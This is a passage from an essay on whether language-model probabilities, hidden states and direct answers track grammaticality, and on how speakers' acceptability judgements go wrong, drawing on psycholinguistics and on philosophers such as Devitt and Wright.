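GPT-2 and Llama 3 are language models of this kind. They work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the token that actually comes next in a text more probable. A researcher can then multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence, as with word pairs, to get its string probability. The result is usually tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In base 10, the logarithm of one in a thousand is −3 and that of one in a million is −6.

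A sentence can have a low string probability without containing any mistake. Long sentences tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, and rare words also lower the probability. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of two sentences that differ only in whether they mention France or Tuvalu. They are equally good English, but the one about France will likely have a higher probability because people write about France more often.

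An unusual meaning can make a grammatical sentence less probable than an ungrammatical one. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is correct and "He went to the store herself" is not, but people write about men far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. The example is from *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), which also reports that GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

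### A correction for length and rare words

In 2017, Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin tried to remove some of these effects. They used a computer to translate well-formed sentences into another language and back, which introduced faults into many of them, and asked people online to rate how natural the results sounded. They then tested how well different models could predict the average ratings. Raw string probabilities did not predict them well, so they tried several corrections. The most successful was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein had introduced in 2012 for another task:

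SLOR(S) = (log P(S) − log U(S)) / n

Here P(S) is the string probability of sentence S, and n is its length in words. U(S) is the product of the frequencies of the words in S. Subtracting log U(S) removes much of the penalty for rare words, and dividing by n adjusts for length.

Lappin (2026) reviews these experiments in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With the correction, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the human ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By 2020, he and others had reached 0.70 to 0.74 with newer models, correcting only for length. SLOR does not suit every model, and *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports poor results with it.

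Lau, Clark and Lappin predicted acceptability, not grammaticality. A model that matched human ratings perfectly would presumably give a good score to the Watergate sentence with an extra *from*.

### Every pair right, but no dividing line

Researchers more often control for length and rare words with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not. Since the two have nearly the same words and meaning, most other influences on their probabilities cancel out. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, a widely used English collection, has 67 sets of about 1,000 pairs each.

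The numbers in this table are invented. The logarithms are to base 10, and for simplicity *is* and *are* are equally common.

| Sentence | Grammatical? | log P | log U | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs are hungry | Yes | −9 | −13 | 1.00 |
| The dogs is hungry | No | −12 | −13 | 0.25 |
| The axolotls are hungry | Yes | −14 | −18 | 1.00 |
| The axolotls is hungry | No | −17 | −18 | 0.25 |
| The sofas are hungry | Yes | −14 | −14 | 0.00 |
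| The sofas is hungry | No | −17 | −14 | −0.75 |

In every pair, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. But "The dogs is hungry" is 100 times as probable as the correct sentences about axolotls and sofas, so any threshold low enough to admit those two sentences also admits the mistake about dogs. SLOR solves the problem for the axolotl sentence, which is improbable only because the word "axolotls" is rare. "The sofas are hungry" still scores below "The dogs is hungry", because "sofas" is a common word and the sentence is improbable for a different reason, which is that sofas are never hungry.

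Hu and colleagues point out that raw probability can't separate correct sentences from incorrect ones if English has no longest sentence. The probabilities of all strings add up to no more than 1. If "The dogs is hungry" has a probability of one in a trillion, at most a trillion strings can be at least that probable, so infinitely many correct sentences must be less probable.

### Messages and errors

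To explain why pairs can work when thresholds fail, Hu and colleagues start from a simple picture of how people produce text. A writer has a message to express, and usually expresses it grammatically but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over every message m that it might express, with g equal to 1 if the wording is grammatical and 0 if it contains an error:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

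They simplify this with several assumptions. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages. Errors are rare and about equally likely for every message. A string with an error is usually close to the correct wording, and each further error makes the string much less probable. Finally, the strings under study are not surrounded by similar strings that express far more probable messages.

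Under these assumptions, the probability of a grammatical string is roughly P(m), the probability that somebody wants to express that message. If writers make an error with probability ε, and there are K equally likely errors, the probability of a string with one particular error is roughly P(m) × ε / K. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the correct sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as each incorrect version, as in the table. P(m) cancels out when comparing two sentences about dogs, but not when comparing a sentence about dogs with one about sofas.

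Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two models for each language, the largest being a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside a model).

They predicted, first, that the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair should rise and fall together, because both depend on the message. In the models, the two probabilities were strongly correlated in both languages. The correlation was generally weaker when the sentences in a pair differed more in meaning, as the theory also implies.

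The second prediction was that a larger difference in log probability within a pair should go with a larger difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The test used existing ratings of English examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and of Chinese examples from a textbook on Chinese syntax. The two differences were correlated in both languages. As expected, the correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs in English, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese.

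Third, they predicted that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not compared within their pairs. They measured separation as the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neither raw probability nor any of four corrections, including SLOR, scored above 0.75. The same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 per cent of minimal pairs.

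Even a model that had learned no grammar would probably assign correlated probabilities to two nearly identical strings, and it would also separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. Neither result is therefore strong evidence that the models have learned grammar. The best evidence that they have learned something about it is the 80 per cent of pairs they got right, together with the match to human ratings. For the remaining fifth of the pairs, it is hard to tell whether the model failed to learn a rule or the two sentences differed too much in meaning.

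The assumption that errors are equally likely for every message is also only approximately true, since Bock and Miller's speakers made more mistakes after phrases like "the key to the cabinets". The minimal-pair test still works as long as most writers choose the correct verb. If most made the same mistake, the incorrect sentence would get the higher probability.

### Water cold and cold laptops

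Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, draw a much more negative conclusion about probabilities. They took sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending. With "water cold" the sentence is ungrammatical, with "cold tears" it is grammatical but strange, and with "cold laptops" it is grammatical but makes no sense. They tested eight models with 50 sentences of each type.

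All eight models gave the sentences like the one about laptops significantly lower probabilities than the ungrammatical ones. For seven models, the probabilities of the merely strange sentences did not differ significantly from those of the ungrammatical ones. For the eighth, the strange sentences were less probable than the ungrammatical ones. Leivada and colleagues compare inferring bad grammar from low probability to inferring that a dish has too much salt because somebody looks disgusted, when the problem could be too much oregano.

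These results are consistent with Hu and colleagues' theory. Changing "water" to "laptops" also changes the message, so the theory doesn't predict that the ungrammatical sentence will always be the least probable. But a low string probability doesn't show what kind of problem a sentence has, and Leivada and colleagues are right that a minimal-pair test works only because someone has already made sure that the two sentences differ in grammar and in little else.

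### A direction inside the model

A language model computes a string's probability from hidden states, which are long lists of numbers it produces while processing the string. These hidden states might distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences even if the probabilities also depend on things other than grammar.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a distinction in 25 models, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden state at the punctuation mark that ends a sentence. They then averaged the states for grammatical sentences, averaged the states for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

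θ = average(grammatical) − average(ungrammatical)

The result, θ, is a direction in the space of possible hidden states. After centring the states around zero, Li and Kim classified a new sentence with state x as grammatical if θ · x was greater than zero. This method is too simple to derive rules of grammar, so if it succeeds, the model must already have done most of the computation needed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

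They calculated one such direction from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested it on BLiMP. They counted a set of sentences as a success if the direction was at least five percentage points more accurate than one calculated from randomly shuffled labels. The smallest model succeeded on 13 per cent of the 67 sets and the best on 94 per cent. But this is a fairly low standard. In a later comparison of five of the strongest models, accuracy on English averaged about 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

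Li and Kim tested whether θ merely tracks string probability, since grammatical sentences are more probable on average. They recalculated θ using grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their collection and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. If θ depended only on probability, it should then do no better than guessing on new sentences. But the largest fall in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved. Accuracy also changed very little when they exaggerated the usual relationship by choosing probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones.

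This is strong evidence that the hidden states contain information about grammaticality beyond string probability. This information does not seem to be mainly about whether a sentence makes sense. When Li and Kim calculated θ from plausible sentences, its accuracy averaged only about one percentage point lower on implausible sentences than on other plausible ones. However, some of the directions for grammaticality also helped to distinguish plausible events from implausible ones.

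Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, had obtained a similar result without using linguists' examples to train their classifier. They took 50,000 sentences from existing text and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words at random. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the hidden states of the originals from those of the copies. It did better than string probability on sentences that people had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, but worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. Though trained only on English sentences, it also beat string probability on most of the tests in six other languages.

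Neither study shows that a model uses this information when it produces text. A classifier can find a pattern in the hidden states that has little effect on which word the model produces next. Li and Kim also leave open how the model places a sentence on one side of the boundary, and whether this depends on anything like an analysis of the sentence's structure.

### Asking a model for its judgement

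Researchers can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists ask speakers. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada did this with three models in 2023. The answers were often wrong and unstable, with a bias towards "yes". Jennifer Hu and others replied in 2024 that the models did much better on the same constructions when tested by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two sentences in each minimal pair.

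According to Hu and colleagues, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its knowledge of grammar. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned the same sentence patterns as any other model and still be unable to answer the question. Leivada and her co-authors objected that people can judge a sentence by itself, so it is unfair to give models a second sentence for comparison. Both sides have a point, but they are asking different questions. Researchers can use any method that reveals what a model has learned, but claiming that models judge sentences as well as people do requires giving both a comparable task.

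Small differences in the task can greatly change how well a model does. Lappin describes an experiment by Yair Lakretz and others on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". Versions of GPT-2 and another model, RoBERTa, almost always chose the right form of *holds* when "near the cabinet" was left out, but did worse than guessing when it was included. Andrew Lampinen then noted that the people in earlier experiments had received instructions, whereas the models had not. When he gave a larger model, Chinchilla, two examples before each test, it did at least as well as people. Multiple-choice results can also mislead, because a model may favour the first or second option whatever its content. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore presents every pair in both orders.

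With newer models, asking directly which sentence is better can be more accurate than comparing the sentences' probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak 2026) tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on where emphasis belongs. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. String probabilities did better than chance for every model, and better than direct questions for the smaller ones. But the largest Gemma 4 model, when asked to choose between two such answers, was right up to 95.3 per cent of the time, far more often than its string probabilities were.

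He suggests that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, which makes the probabilities of such sentences less informative. To test this, he marked emphasis with random strings of punctuation instead. As he had predicted, accuracy fell more for string probabilities than for the choice between two answers. Both sentences about Phil are grammatical, so the experiment doesn't directly test grammaticality. But Lappin reports similar results for acceptability from a 2026 study by Jang and others. When they asked the model InternVL3-8B to rate sentences, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.88, while its corrected probabilities correlated with them at 0.72.

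So asking models about grammar is no longer clearly worse than using their string probabilities, at least for larger models, but the two methods may not measure the same thing. In 2025, Siyuan Song and others looked for signs that models' answers about grammar draw on the same knowledge as their string probabilities, and found none. A model might answer correctly because its training text included grammar books, much as a person can learn from a book that a Latin sentence is wrong without being able to speak Latin. Another explanation, from Pasternak, is that answers reflect how a model processes a sentence it receives, and probabilities reflect how it produces one. He also notes that failing to find a connection does not prove there is none.

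### Two meanings of "usage statistics"

Models may learn from grammar books, which shows that the claim that nobody can work out what is correct from usage statistics is ambiguous. "Usage statistics" may mean how often people say something, or anything that a computer could calculate from a body of text. Such text contains judgements about correctness as well as examples of use. People write "sorry, I meant *is*", correct one another in online discussions and put *sic* after other people's mistakes. Textbooks mark ungrammatical sentences with asterisks. Li and Kim point out that their models' training text may include language lessons and research papers about grammaticality, even the one that introduced BLiMP.

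The results on string probability count against using raw frequency as the standard of correctness. Even when a model estimates the probability of sentences that nobody has written, and researchers correct for length and rare words, the estimates still mix grammar with what people like to write about. The studies of hidden states, however, suggest that a computer can work out a good deal of what is grammatical from text. Wang and colleagues' classifier is the most striking case, because nobody had to mark its training sentences as correct or incorrect, though they did rely on their own knowledge that randomly damaging a sentence usually makes it ungrammatical.

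None of these studies shows how much the models' success depends on corrections and discussions of mistakes in their training text. Li and Kim suggest repeating their experiments with a model trained on text with a controlled amount of such material. If a model did equally well without any, ordinary use would be enough to recover much of the distinction. If it did much worse, current models' success would depend partly on judgements that people have written down.

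Even a perfect result would not show that the training text determines which sentences are correct. A program might work out the rules of chess from records of games and the commentary on them, but the records don't make a move legal. A model's hidden states also contain countless directions, and Li and Kim could identify one with grammaticality because they already had sentences that linguists and other speakers had judged. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier without such judgements but still needed them to check whether it was right.

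## How speakers' judgements go wrong

Researchers can test a language model's grammar only against sentences that people have already judged. Most of syntax also rests on such judgements, and often the judge is the linguist who wrote the paper, perhaps after asking a few colleagues. Speakers' judgement is not itself the standard of correctness, so even a large survey could not settle every question of grammar. Speakers accept some sentences that they later agree are wrong and reject others that they later agree are right. Some also deny using forms that other people have heard them use.

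### Asking people how a sentence sounds

The simplest way to collect judgements is to have people rate one sentence at a time, usually from 1 (least acceptable) to 7 (most acceptable). In a variant called magnitude estimation, the experimenter gives a reference sentence a score, such as 100, and asks people to score other sentences in proportion, so that one twice as acceptable gets 200. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), who used both methods in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, note that people don't seem to work out the proportions and treat the task as a rating scale with no upper end. Since some people rate more generously than others, researchers usually adjust each person's ratings for their average and spread.

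In a forced-choice task, people see two sentences together and pick the more acceptable one. This method detects small differences better than ratings do, but it doesn't show whether the chosen sentence is acceptable or only less bad than the other.

All these tasks measure acceptability, not grammaticality. Sprouse and colleagues note that linguists generally assume speakers have no conscious access to their mental grammar, so a speaker can report only how a sentence sounds.

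### How well the judgements hold up

Critics have complained for at least fifty years that linguists' informal judgements are unreliable. *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax* (Sprouse and Almeida, 2012) checked this by testing all 469 American English examples from David Adger's popular textbook *Core Syntax* on 440 people. The results confirmed at least 98 per cent of the textbook's judgements.

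Textbooks contain many easy examples, so research articles are a harder test of linguists' judgements. Sprouse and colleagues randomly sampled 149 pairs of sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* for 2001 to 2010. In each pair, a linguist had reported that one sentence was worse. The researchers wrote eight versions of each pair with different words, and 936 people judged them, 312 in each of three tasks. In the forced-choice task, people significantly preferred the sentence that the linguist preferred in 141 pairs, or about 95 per cent, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. The lowest estimate, from the magnitude estimation task with a stricter statistical test, was 85 per cent. In two pairs, people in all three tasks significantly preferred the sentence that the journal had marked as worse.

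Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, objected that random samples include many judgements that nobody would question. The textbook, for example, marks "The bear snuffleds" as ungrammatical. They also suspected that judgements about other languages are less reliable than those about English, because fewer reviewers can check them. They therefore selected 14 published sentence pairs in Hebrew and 14 in Japanese that they, as native speakers, found doubtful, and added four uncontroversial pairs in each language. The raters were 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers.

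The ratings easily confirmed all the uncontroversial pairs. Of the doubtful pairs, they confirmed 7 of the 14 in Hebrew and 10 of the 14 in Japanese. These rates are a poor guide to Hebrew or Japanese syntax as a whole, since Linzen and Oseki looked for weak examples. One article with more than a hundred Hebrew examples supplied only three of the doubtful pairs. But the results suggest that a native speaker who knows the field can often spot a bad judgement. Linzen and Oseki suggest that linguists may publish such judgements because people tend to be less critical of evidence for their own theories.

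Even a judgement that holds up can be hard to interpret. A Hebrew sentence meaning "The books disappeared from the library", with the verb before the subject, averaged 6.06 out of 7, although a linguist had marked it as ungrammatical. The sentence it was paired with was rated reliably higher, at 6.81. A Japanese sentence meaning "Who bought what why?" averaged only 2.89, although it was supposed to be grammatical. Both Hebrew sentences may be correct, with speakers preferring one of them, and the Japanese question may be correct but awkward.

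These studies also average over many people. Schoenmakers (2025), in *How a simple increase in the number of items…*, examined judgements in experiments on "islands", parts of a sentence that a question word cannot easily move out of. He found that individual participants' judgements were only moderately reliable, and he recommends showing each person at least six examples of every sentence type.

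The most serious limit on all this evidence is that agreement doesn't prove a judgement correct. Sprouse and colleagues emphasise that when linguists and ordinary speakers agree about a sentence, they may both be right or both be wrong. Speakers make some errors so regularly that a survey would confirm the mistaken judgement.

### Bad sentences that sound fine

Most English speakers accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" when they first hear it, but have trouble when they try to say what it means. "More people have been to Russia than elephants have" compares the number of people who have been there with the number of elephants. The first sentence has no second number to compare. Restoring the missing words makes the problem obvious: "More people have been to Russia than I have been to Russia."

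A comparative illusion is a sentence that sounds acceptable but makes no coherent comparison, such as "More students have been to Russia than I have". *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (Zhang, Wang and Shain, 2025) reports an experiment in which 494 native speakers of English rated such sentences about as highly as sound ones like "Many students have been to Russia more than I have". The illusion was stronger when the subject after "than" was a pronoun, as in "than I have", than when it was a noun phrase, as in "than the teacher has".

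*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how a language model reasons, cites earlier experiments in which people rated comparative illusions below matched controls and read them more slowly. The choice of sentences probably explains much of the conflict. The study's example is "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did". The subject after "than" is a name, whereas the strongest illusions have a pronoun there, and people normally graduate from high school only once. According to *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023), both the form of the subject and whether the event can be repeated affect the strength of the illusion.

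*The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion* (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, 2018) proposes that readers take "More people have been to Russia than I have" as a comparison of events, roughly "People have been to Russia more often than…", and don't notice that the ending rules this out. On this account, repetition matters because people can go to Russia many times, which makes the reading tempting. A rival explanation, that each half of the sentence matches a familiar pattern, doesn't explain why nobody accepts "Mary is too tall as Bill has", which also joins two familiar halves.

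Zhang and colleagues explain the illusion as a sensible guess about what the speaker meant. Listeners know that speakers make slips and that they themselves mishear, so they should weigh each possible intended sentence by two probabilities:

P(intended | heard) ∝ P(intended) × P(heard | intended)

"People have been to Russia more than I have" is a likely thing to want to say, and a speaker who puts *more* in the wrong place produces something very close to the illusion "More people have been to Russia than I have". Zhang and colleagues used language models and people's responses to estimate how likely speakers are to intend such meanings and make such slips. From these estimates they could partly predict which illusions people would rate higher, including the higher ratings for illusions with pronouns. If they are right, someone who accepts the sentence is approving what the speaker probably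 meant, and has not properly judged the words. Some people may approve the meaning and also notice that the words are wrong. In 2024, Dario Paape let participants say separately whether they understood a sentence and whether it was incorrect. Most said they understood the illusions, and some of these also called them incorrect.

Readers probably miss the mistake in Pullum's sentence about Watergate, "a disaster from which" Nixon's second term "was destined never to recover from", for a simpler reason. English allows both "from which it never recovered" and "which it never recovered from", and the sentence mixes the two. Twelve words separate *which* from *recover* in the full sentence, so a reader may have forgotten the first *from* before reaching the second. Pullum reports no experiment, but anyone can test this explanation by shortening the sentence. The mistake is much easier to see in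 "a disaster from which it recovered from".

Forgetting also seems to explain why people can overlook a missing verb. In "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack," the clinic had hired the nurse and the patient met Jack, but "the nurse" has no verb. A complete version would be "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." In 1999, Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported that people rated sentences of this type no worse without the middle verb phrase than with it. They suggested that readers expecting three verbs run short of memory and forget one of them.

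Memory alone may not fully explain the illusion. Shravan Vasishth and others reported in 2010 that English readers read the sentences more easily when the verb was missing, but German readers slowed down, which suggests they noticed the gap. German puts the verb at the end of subordinate clauses, so its speakers get more practice at waiting for verbs. Later experiments produced the illusion with some German sentences, so practice probably reduces it without preventing it.

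### A good sentence that sounds bad

"The horse raced past the barn fell" is the most famous example of a correct sentence that people reject. The psychologist Thomas Bever published it in 1970. Readers take *raced* as the main verb, so the sentence seems complete at *barn* and they can't fit *fell* into it. It means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell down. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its beginning leads readers towards the wrong structure.

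*Raced* can be a past tense, as in "the horse raced", or a participle, as in "the horse was raced", but *ridden* can only be a participle. The explanation therefore predicts that "The horse ridden past the barn fell" would be much easier to understand than the same sentence with *raced*. It is, even though the larger structure is the same.

### Right about the grammar, wrong about the meaning

People who call "No head injury is too trivial to ignore" good English are right, but most misread it as saying that one should never ignore a head injury. "No missile is too small to ban" means that one can ban any missile, however small. The sentence about injuries follows the same pattern, so it means that one can ignore any head injury, however trivial. This is such an odd thing to say that readers substitute the sensible message.

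Wellwood and colleagues mention a similar error. When researchers asked whether a man can marry his widow's sister, 30 per cent of people said yes, although a man with a widow is dead. These two errors show how easily people can miss what a sentence means, which is also part of the explanation for comparative illusions. They don't show that people misjudge grammar, because neither sentence breaks a rule of English.

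### Judgements that change with repetition

Linguists who spend hours studying the same kind of ungrammatical sentence often find that it starts to sound better. They call this satiation. In 2000, William Snyder tested it with a questionnaire that mixed several kinds of ungrammatical question and repeated each kind five times with different words. By the end, people were more willing to accept questions like "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?" but not questions like "Who does Mary think that likes John?"

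Sprouse argued in 2009 that much of this effect came from the design of Snyder's questionnaire, which had more bad sentences than good ones. People who expect to say "yes" about half the time may start saying it more often. When Sprouse balanced the two, he mostly failed to reproduce the effect. In other experiments, ratings of middling sentences of every kind rose early in a session and then levelled off below full acceptability. People may just be getting used to the task.

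Speakers can come to accept a sentence they first rejected after seeing similar ones repeatedly, an effect called satiation. If acceptance were the standard of correctness, a question could be ungrammatical at the start of a session and grammatical at the end, although English hadn't changed. Satiation is also a problem for linguists' own judgements, since they have usually seen the disputed examples far more often than anyone else.

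### Denying one's own usage

In Standard English, *anymore* needs a negative or something like one, as in "That show isn't funny anymore." Many speakers in Philadelphia and elsewhere also use it in positive sentences, where it means "nowadays". When the linguist William Labov and his colleagues asked Philadelphians about this in the 1970s, some said they never used *anymore* this way, and had trouble working out what it meant. The researchers were inclined to believe one of them, a 58-year-old builder, but two weeks later they heard him use it in "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore? Johnny Carson."

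Labov reported about a dozen such speakers, and the form follows a regular pattern in their community, so their remarks are unlikely to be slips. They may have been judging the form by Standard English, or unable to imagine a natural occasion for it. Unlike an illusion, their error persisted when they thought harder. Labov concluded that when people use a language more consistently than they judge it, linguists should go by the use.

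### What makes a judgement mistaken?

When two lines of the same length look different, a ruler can show that the eye is wrong. Linguists have no comparable way to measure grammaticality, so it is not obvious what entitles them to call a speaker's judgement an error. Pullum maintains that a speaker's feeling about a string of words is a fact about the speaker, neither correct nor incorrect. The sentence about Russia may indeed sound fine to somebody, and the mistake, if there is one, is to conclude that it is fine.

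The most natural answer is that speakers correct themselves. They stop accepting the sentence about Russia when they try to say what it compares, and the Watergate sentence when somebody points out the two *from*s. They can do this without knowing any linguistics. Their later judgement is also better informed, because they now know both how the sentence sounded and what they had overlooked.

Speakers' other judgements support the view that Bever's sentence, "The horse raced past the barn fell", is grammatical. Anyone who accepts "The horse ridden past the barn fell" accepts the structure of Bever's sentence. The same speakers accept "Horses raced too young often go lame", so they also allow *raced* as a participle in this position. To reject Bever's sentence as ungrammatical, they would need an exception that covers it but not the other two, and nothing else in their judgements suggests one.

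Dismissing some judgements as errors is open to objection, because the theorist chooses both which comparisons to make and which judgements to explain away. Suppose one linguist's grammar allows unlimited embedding, and another's allows only one level. When people reject "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased ran away", which has two levels, the first linguist says that their memory failed, and the second says that they judged correctly. If each can dismiss whatever doesn't fit, no judgement could count against either grammar.

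A linguist shouldn't dismiss a judgement merely because the grammar disagrees with it. But an explanation of an error usually makes a prediction that the linguist can check without assuming the grammar. If readers reject Bever's sentence because *raced* misleads them, they should accept it more readily with an unambiguous participle. If they overlook the second *from* because it comes so late, they should notice it in a shorter sentence. Such explanations can also fail. For example, a linguist who claimed that English allows "Is our children learning?" couldn't plausibly blame limited memory for people's rejection of it, because it has only four words and people still reject it after reading it as slowly as they like.

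Linguists still disagree about whether English grammar forbids "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?" or whether the question is only hard to process. A person who comes to accept it after many repetitions may have overcome the difficulty, or may just have stopped noticing what is wrong. It helps to ask whether the person has discovered anything. Someone who comes to understand Bever's sentence, "The horse raced past the barn fell", can say who raced the horse, or at least that somebody did, and can apply the discovery to new examples at once. If a person's ratings have only drifted upwards, they may be able to say only that the question sounds better.

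Reflection can also make judgements worse. Someone taught at school not to split infinitives may, on reflection, condemn a sentence that had sounded good to them. Labov's builder had time to reflect and was wrong about his own speech. So a considered judgement deserves more weight when the speaker can identify what they missed, and less when they are only recalling a rule. It's harder to say what would correct an error that every speaker kept after reflection. Some philosophers hold that a sentence is correct because rules and judgements support it once people have adjusted each to fit the other, a state called reflective equilibrium. But a linguist can find errors by adjusting rules and judgements in this way without accepting that view.

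### Devitt and the voice of competence

Whether linguists should trust these judgements also depends on where they come from. Many followers of Chomsky think that speakers' intuitions about sentences express their competence, the grammar in their minds. On this view, an untrained speaker's immediate reaction is valuable because it comes from the system that linguists want to study, and it goes wrong only when something else interferes, such as limited memory or a distracting meaning.

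In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), the philosopher Michael Devitt rejects what he calls the "voice of competence" view, that speakers' intuitions come from an inner system containing the truth about their language. He compares a speaker's intuition to the reaction of a palaeontologist who sees a piece of white stone in a rock and immediately says "a pig's jawbone". She can do this because she has seen many bones and learned a good deal about them, not because she has an inner system containing the truth about pigs. Speakers have likewise heard and produced many sentences, and their intuitions are quick opinions based on that experience. Competence in a language may be like skill at typing, which a person can have without knowing which finger presses the *c*.

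Devitt agrees that the competence has a role. On his account, a speaker tries to understand a string of words, notices how that goes, and forms an opinion. The competence supplies the experience, but the speaker has to judge what the experience indicates. If Devitt is right, a mistaken judgement is an ordinary false opinion, and linguists can correct it with any evidence about the language, including recordings of what people say. This account fits Labov's builder well, because his competence produced the sentence about Johnny Carson even though he believed he would never say such a thing.

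Devitt's opponents reply that hearing a bad sentence is less like forming an opinion than he suggests. "The dogs is hungry" sounds wrong before anyone has thought about it, even to people who have no opinions about grammar. Georges Rey compares this to vision, which presents a scene already organised into objects at various distances. Steven Gross has considered a more modest idea, that the system for processing sentences sends an error signal when something goes wrong, which causes the feeling of unacceptability. If so, Bever's sentence triggers the signal by mistake, and the sentence about Russia should trigger it but doesn't. But the signal alone doesn't distinguish bad grammar from a difficult sentence, so the speaker still has to interpret it, which preserves much of Devitt's view.

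Devitt concludes that linguists should have better intuitions than ordinary speakers because they know more about language. Jennifer Culbertson and Steven Gross tested this in 2009 by comparing people with different amounts of training. Syntacticians and people with little or no training in syntax largely agreed in their judgements. The least consistent group had no background in cognitive science, and Culbertson and Gross suspected that its members were unfamiliar with the task rather than worse at judging sentences. Devitt can answer that everyone has enough experience to judge ordinary sentences well, just as people can recognise a horse without being zoologists.

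Expertise might affect judgements more in difficult cases, but it is unclear whether it makes them more or less reliable. Frederick Newmeyer suggested in 1983 that linguists are better at ignoring an implausible meaning or a rare word. Critics suspect that linguists' theories bias their judgements. In 2013, Sprouse and colleagues knew of no study that had tested these possibilities on the sentences that linguists and other speakers judged differently.

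Devitt holds that people who accept the sentence about Russia have a false opinion about English, while his opponents hold that some other part of the mind has kept these people's judgement from reflecting their competence. Neither side thinks a sentence is correct just because a speaker judges it to be.

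## Whether all speakers could be wrong together

Devitt and his opponents agree that one speaker can misjudge a sentence. It is less clear that all the speakers of a language could misjudge one together, because English comes from nowhere except the people who speak it. Someone who thinks that correctness depends on speakers' judgement can therefore set aside hasty reactions and individual lapses, and define it like this:

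A sentence is correct in a variety if and only if competent speakers of that variety would judge it correct in suitable conditions.

Judgement-dependence is the view that a sentence is correct if and only if competent speakers in suitable conditions would judge it correct, and that it is correct *because* they would. If the view is right, competent speakers in suitable conditions can't all be wrong.

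It is hard to say which conditions are suitable. Suppose they require rested native speakers who have read the sentence twice and have no theory of grammar to defend. Many such people will still accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" and reject "The horse raced past the barn fell". The definition then makes the first sentence correct and the second incorrect, when the reverse is true. A defender could add conditions to exclude these errors, but seems to need to know which judgements are errors before choosing the conditions.

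Alternatively, suitable conditions could be defined as whatever conditions lead speakers to judge correctly. This version has no counterexamples, but only because it is true by definition, so it doesn't show that correctness depends on speakers' judgement. The number of pebbles on a beach is also even if and only if people would judge it even in conditions that led them to the right answer, yet the number doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Defining a competent speaker as one who judges sentences correctly would cause the same problem.

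### Red things and square things

Even if a defender found suitable conditions, the definition would leave open whether speakers' judgements explain correctness or correctness explains their judgements. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Euthyphro thinks an action is pious because the gods love it, and Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious. Crispin Wright similarly asks whether human judgements in some area determine the facts or only track facts that hold independently of them.

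As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, Wright developed his test with colours and shapes. For colour, suitable conditions include an attentive observer with normal eyesight and the light found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. He then considers this formula:

If suitable conditions obtain, then (x is red ↔ the observer judges that x is red).

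Wright puts the conditions at the front of his formula because of an example about a chameleon. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. If somebody turned on the light to see it properly, it would turn green and the observer would judge it green, but that doesn't mean it was green in the dark. Something similar could happen in grammar if a linguist asked every speaker of a small language about a form that nobody used, and the question led them to adopt it. Wright's formula avoids the problem by covering only cases where the conditions are actually met, but this leaves out nearly all sentences, because nobody ever judges them in such conditions.

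Wright holds that judgements determine the facts only if the formula passes four tests:

- Anyone who has the concept can know that the formula is true by reflection alone.
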